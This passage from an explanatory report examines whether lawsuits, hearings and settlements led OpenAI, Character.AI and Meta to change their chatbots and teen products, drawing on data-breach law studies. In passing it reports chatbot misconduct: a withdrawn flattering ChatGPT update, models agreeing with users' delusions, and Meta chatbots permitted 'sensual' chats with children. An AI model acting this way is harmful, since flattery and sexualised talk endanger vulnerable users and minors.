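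| September and October 2025 | The FTC opens its inquiry, bereaved parents testify in the Senate and California enacts SB 243 | Launches parental controls and updates its model's replies to people in crisis |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Seven more suits | Starts estimating users' ages and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| May 2026 | More private suits, and a criminal investigation in Florida | Introduces Trusted Contact |

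The first two changes came before the Raines sued. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update about three days after releasing it, much sooner than a court could have acted. Complaints worked quickly because millions of people could see the fault and OpenAI could restore the previous version. Few people would see a fault that puts one user in 100,000 in hospital, and OpenAI could not fix it by restoring the previous version.

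Parental controls are the change most likely to have resulted from a lawsuit. OpenAI announced its plan for them on the day the Raines sued and launched them less than five weeks later, before any judge had ruled on the family's claims. But the FTC inquiry and the Senate hearing came between the announcement and the launch, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause. The link to lawsuits is weaker for the removal of GPT-4o. Several plaintiffs blamed that model, but OpenAI said it removed the model because only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

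OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of serious danger in what the user has said about self-harm. Rinkerman writes that OpenAI introduced the feature partly because of concern about self-harm. It is optional, and someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her family, might never have turned it on.

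The clearest court order affecting ChatGPT so far, which Jane Doe obtained in April 2026, covered a single account and did not change the model.

### Would the changes have happened anyway?

Companies have also changed their chatbots after bad publicity alone. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation the next day. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. So a developer facing both news stories and lawsuits might have changed its product without the lawsuits.

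But many of the news stories were about lawsuits. Garcia's complaint put her son's conversations with the chatbot on the public record, and the Raines' complaint did the same for Adam's, so reporters and legislators could quote them. A suit can have this effect on the day it is filed, whether or not the plaintiff wins. The pressure is greater when the case involves a death or another severe injury, since Tamlyn Hunt's warnings about elections and tourism in Hawaii put much less pressure on OpenAI.

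A better test would run the same conversations through several companies' models before and after one company was sued. If only that company's model improved, the lawsuit would be a likely cause. OpenAI's own tests showed better replies about suicide after the Raines sued, but Axios reported in 2026 that chatbots generally were getting better at recognizing suicide risk. Some of OpenAI's improvement may have been part of that wider trend.

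The changes also follow the kinds of cases lawyers have brought, and mostly concern children, suicide and psychological crises. None of the measures in either table would have caught the wrong answer about Ruth's medicines, and only the withdrawn update and the break reminders have much to do with ordinary flattery or loneliness.

### What the states required of Meta

The most detailed enforceable changes so far concern social media. In 2023 a group of states sued Meta, claiming that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled families about the risks. A trial began in federal court on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta settled less than ten days later.

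According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Meta would pay the $17.1 billion over ten years, or at most about $1.7 billion a year. That is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion, so the restrictions may matter more to the company than the money.

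The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the restrictions, which needed a judge's approval. By default, users under 18 would be limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift these limits. Meta would have to silence notifications at night and during school, hide the number of likes from minors, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor would check compliance and could take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

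Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat was stricter than a two-hour limit, but the company could have ended it at any time. If a judge approves Meta's settlement, Meta will need the court's permission to drop its limits, and the states can ask the court to punish a violation. The states also will not have to take Meta's word for what it has done, because the auditor will check.

The settlement partly addresses the problem that defeated Hunt, whose judge thought an order against one company would achieve little while its competitors carried on. If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urges TikTok and YouTube to join, because teenagers who face a limit on one app "simply move to another." Meta also has a commercial interest in its rivals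 facing the same limits.

*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. EPIC also says the deal does not do enough about Meta's use of data. The settlement took three years to reach and came after a trial had started. California's summary of it mentions no restrictions on Meta's chatbots. The nine states suing OpenAI could still ask for an auditor and similar limits on use by minors.

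### Evidence from data breaches

Chatbot lawsuits are too recent for a good statistical study, but researchers have had two decades to study data breaches. California's law requiring companies to tell people about stolen data took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not yet.

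*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, used identity theft reports made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The true reduction could be larger if notification letters prompted some victims to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, because the FTC's figures include only reported thefts.

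Aniket Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) used FTC data on identity theft reports to compare each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend. Basic notification laws had no meaningful effect on reports. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. Laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches seemed to increase them by about 4%, perhaps because people received too many warnings or because the warnings prompted more people to report. A chatbot law that required companies to report incidents to a regulator might therefore achieve more than one that only required them to warn users.

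Neither study shows why identity theft fell. Companies may have improved their security, or people who received a letter may have watched their accounts more closely. A chatbot user can check an answer about medicines after a warning, but a warning is less likely to help someone with a delusion.

There is less evidence about lawsuits themselves. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, David Hoffman and Acquisti examined more than 230 federal suits from 2000 to 2010. The odds that a company would be sued were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and about six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. The researchers did not study whether the suits improved security, and companies that offered monitoring may have differed in other ways.

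Still, the result suggests how companies may respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Credit monitoring helps people after a data theft but doesn't prevent the next one. If it also makes a suit less likely, a company may find it a better investment than stronger security. Similarly, a crisis hotline pop-up could appeal to a chatbot developer because it is cheap, visible and useful in court, even if the model keeps agreeing with a user's delusions.
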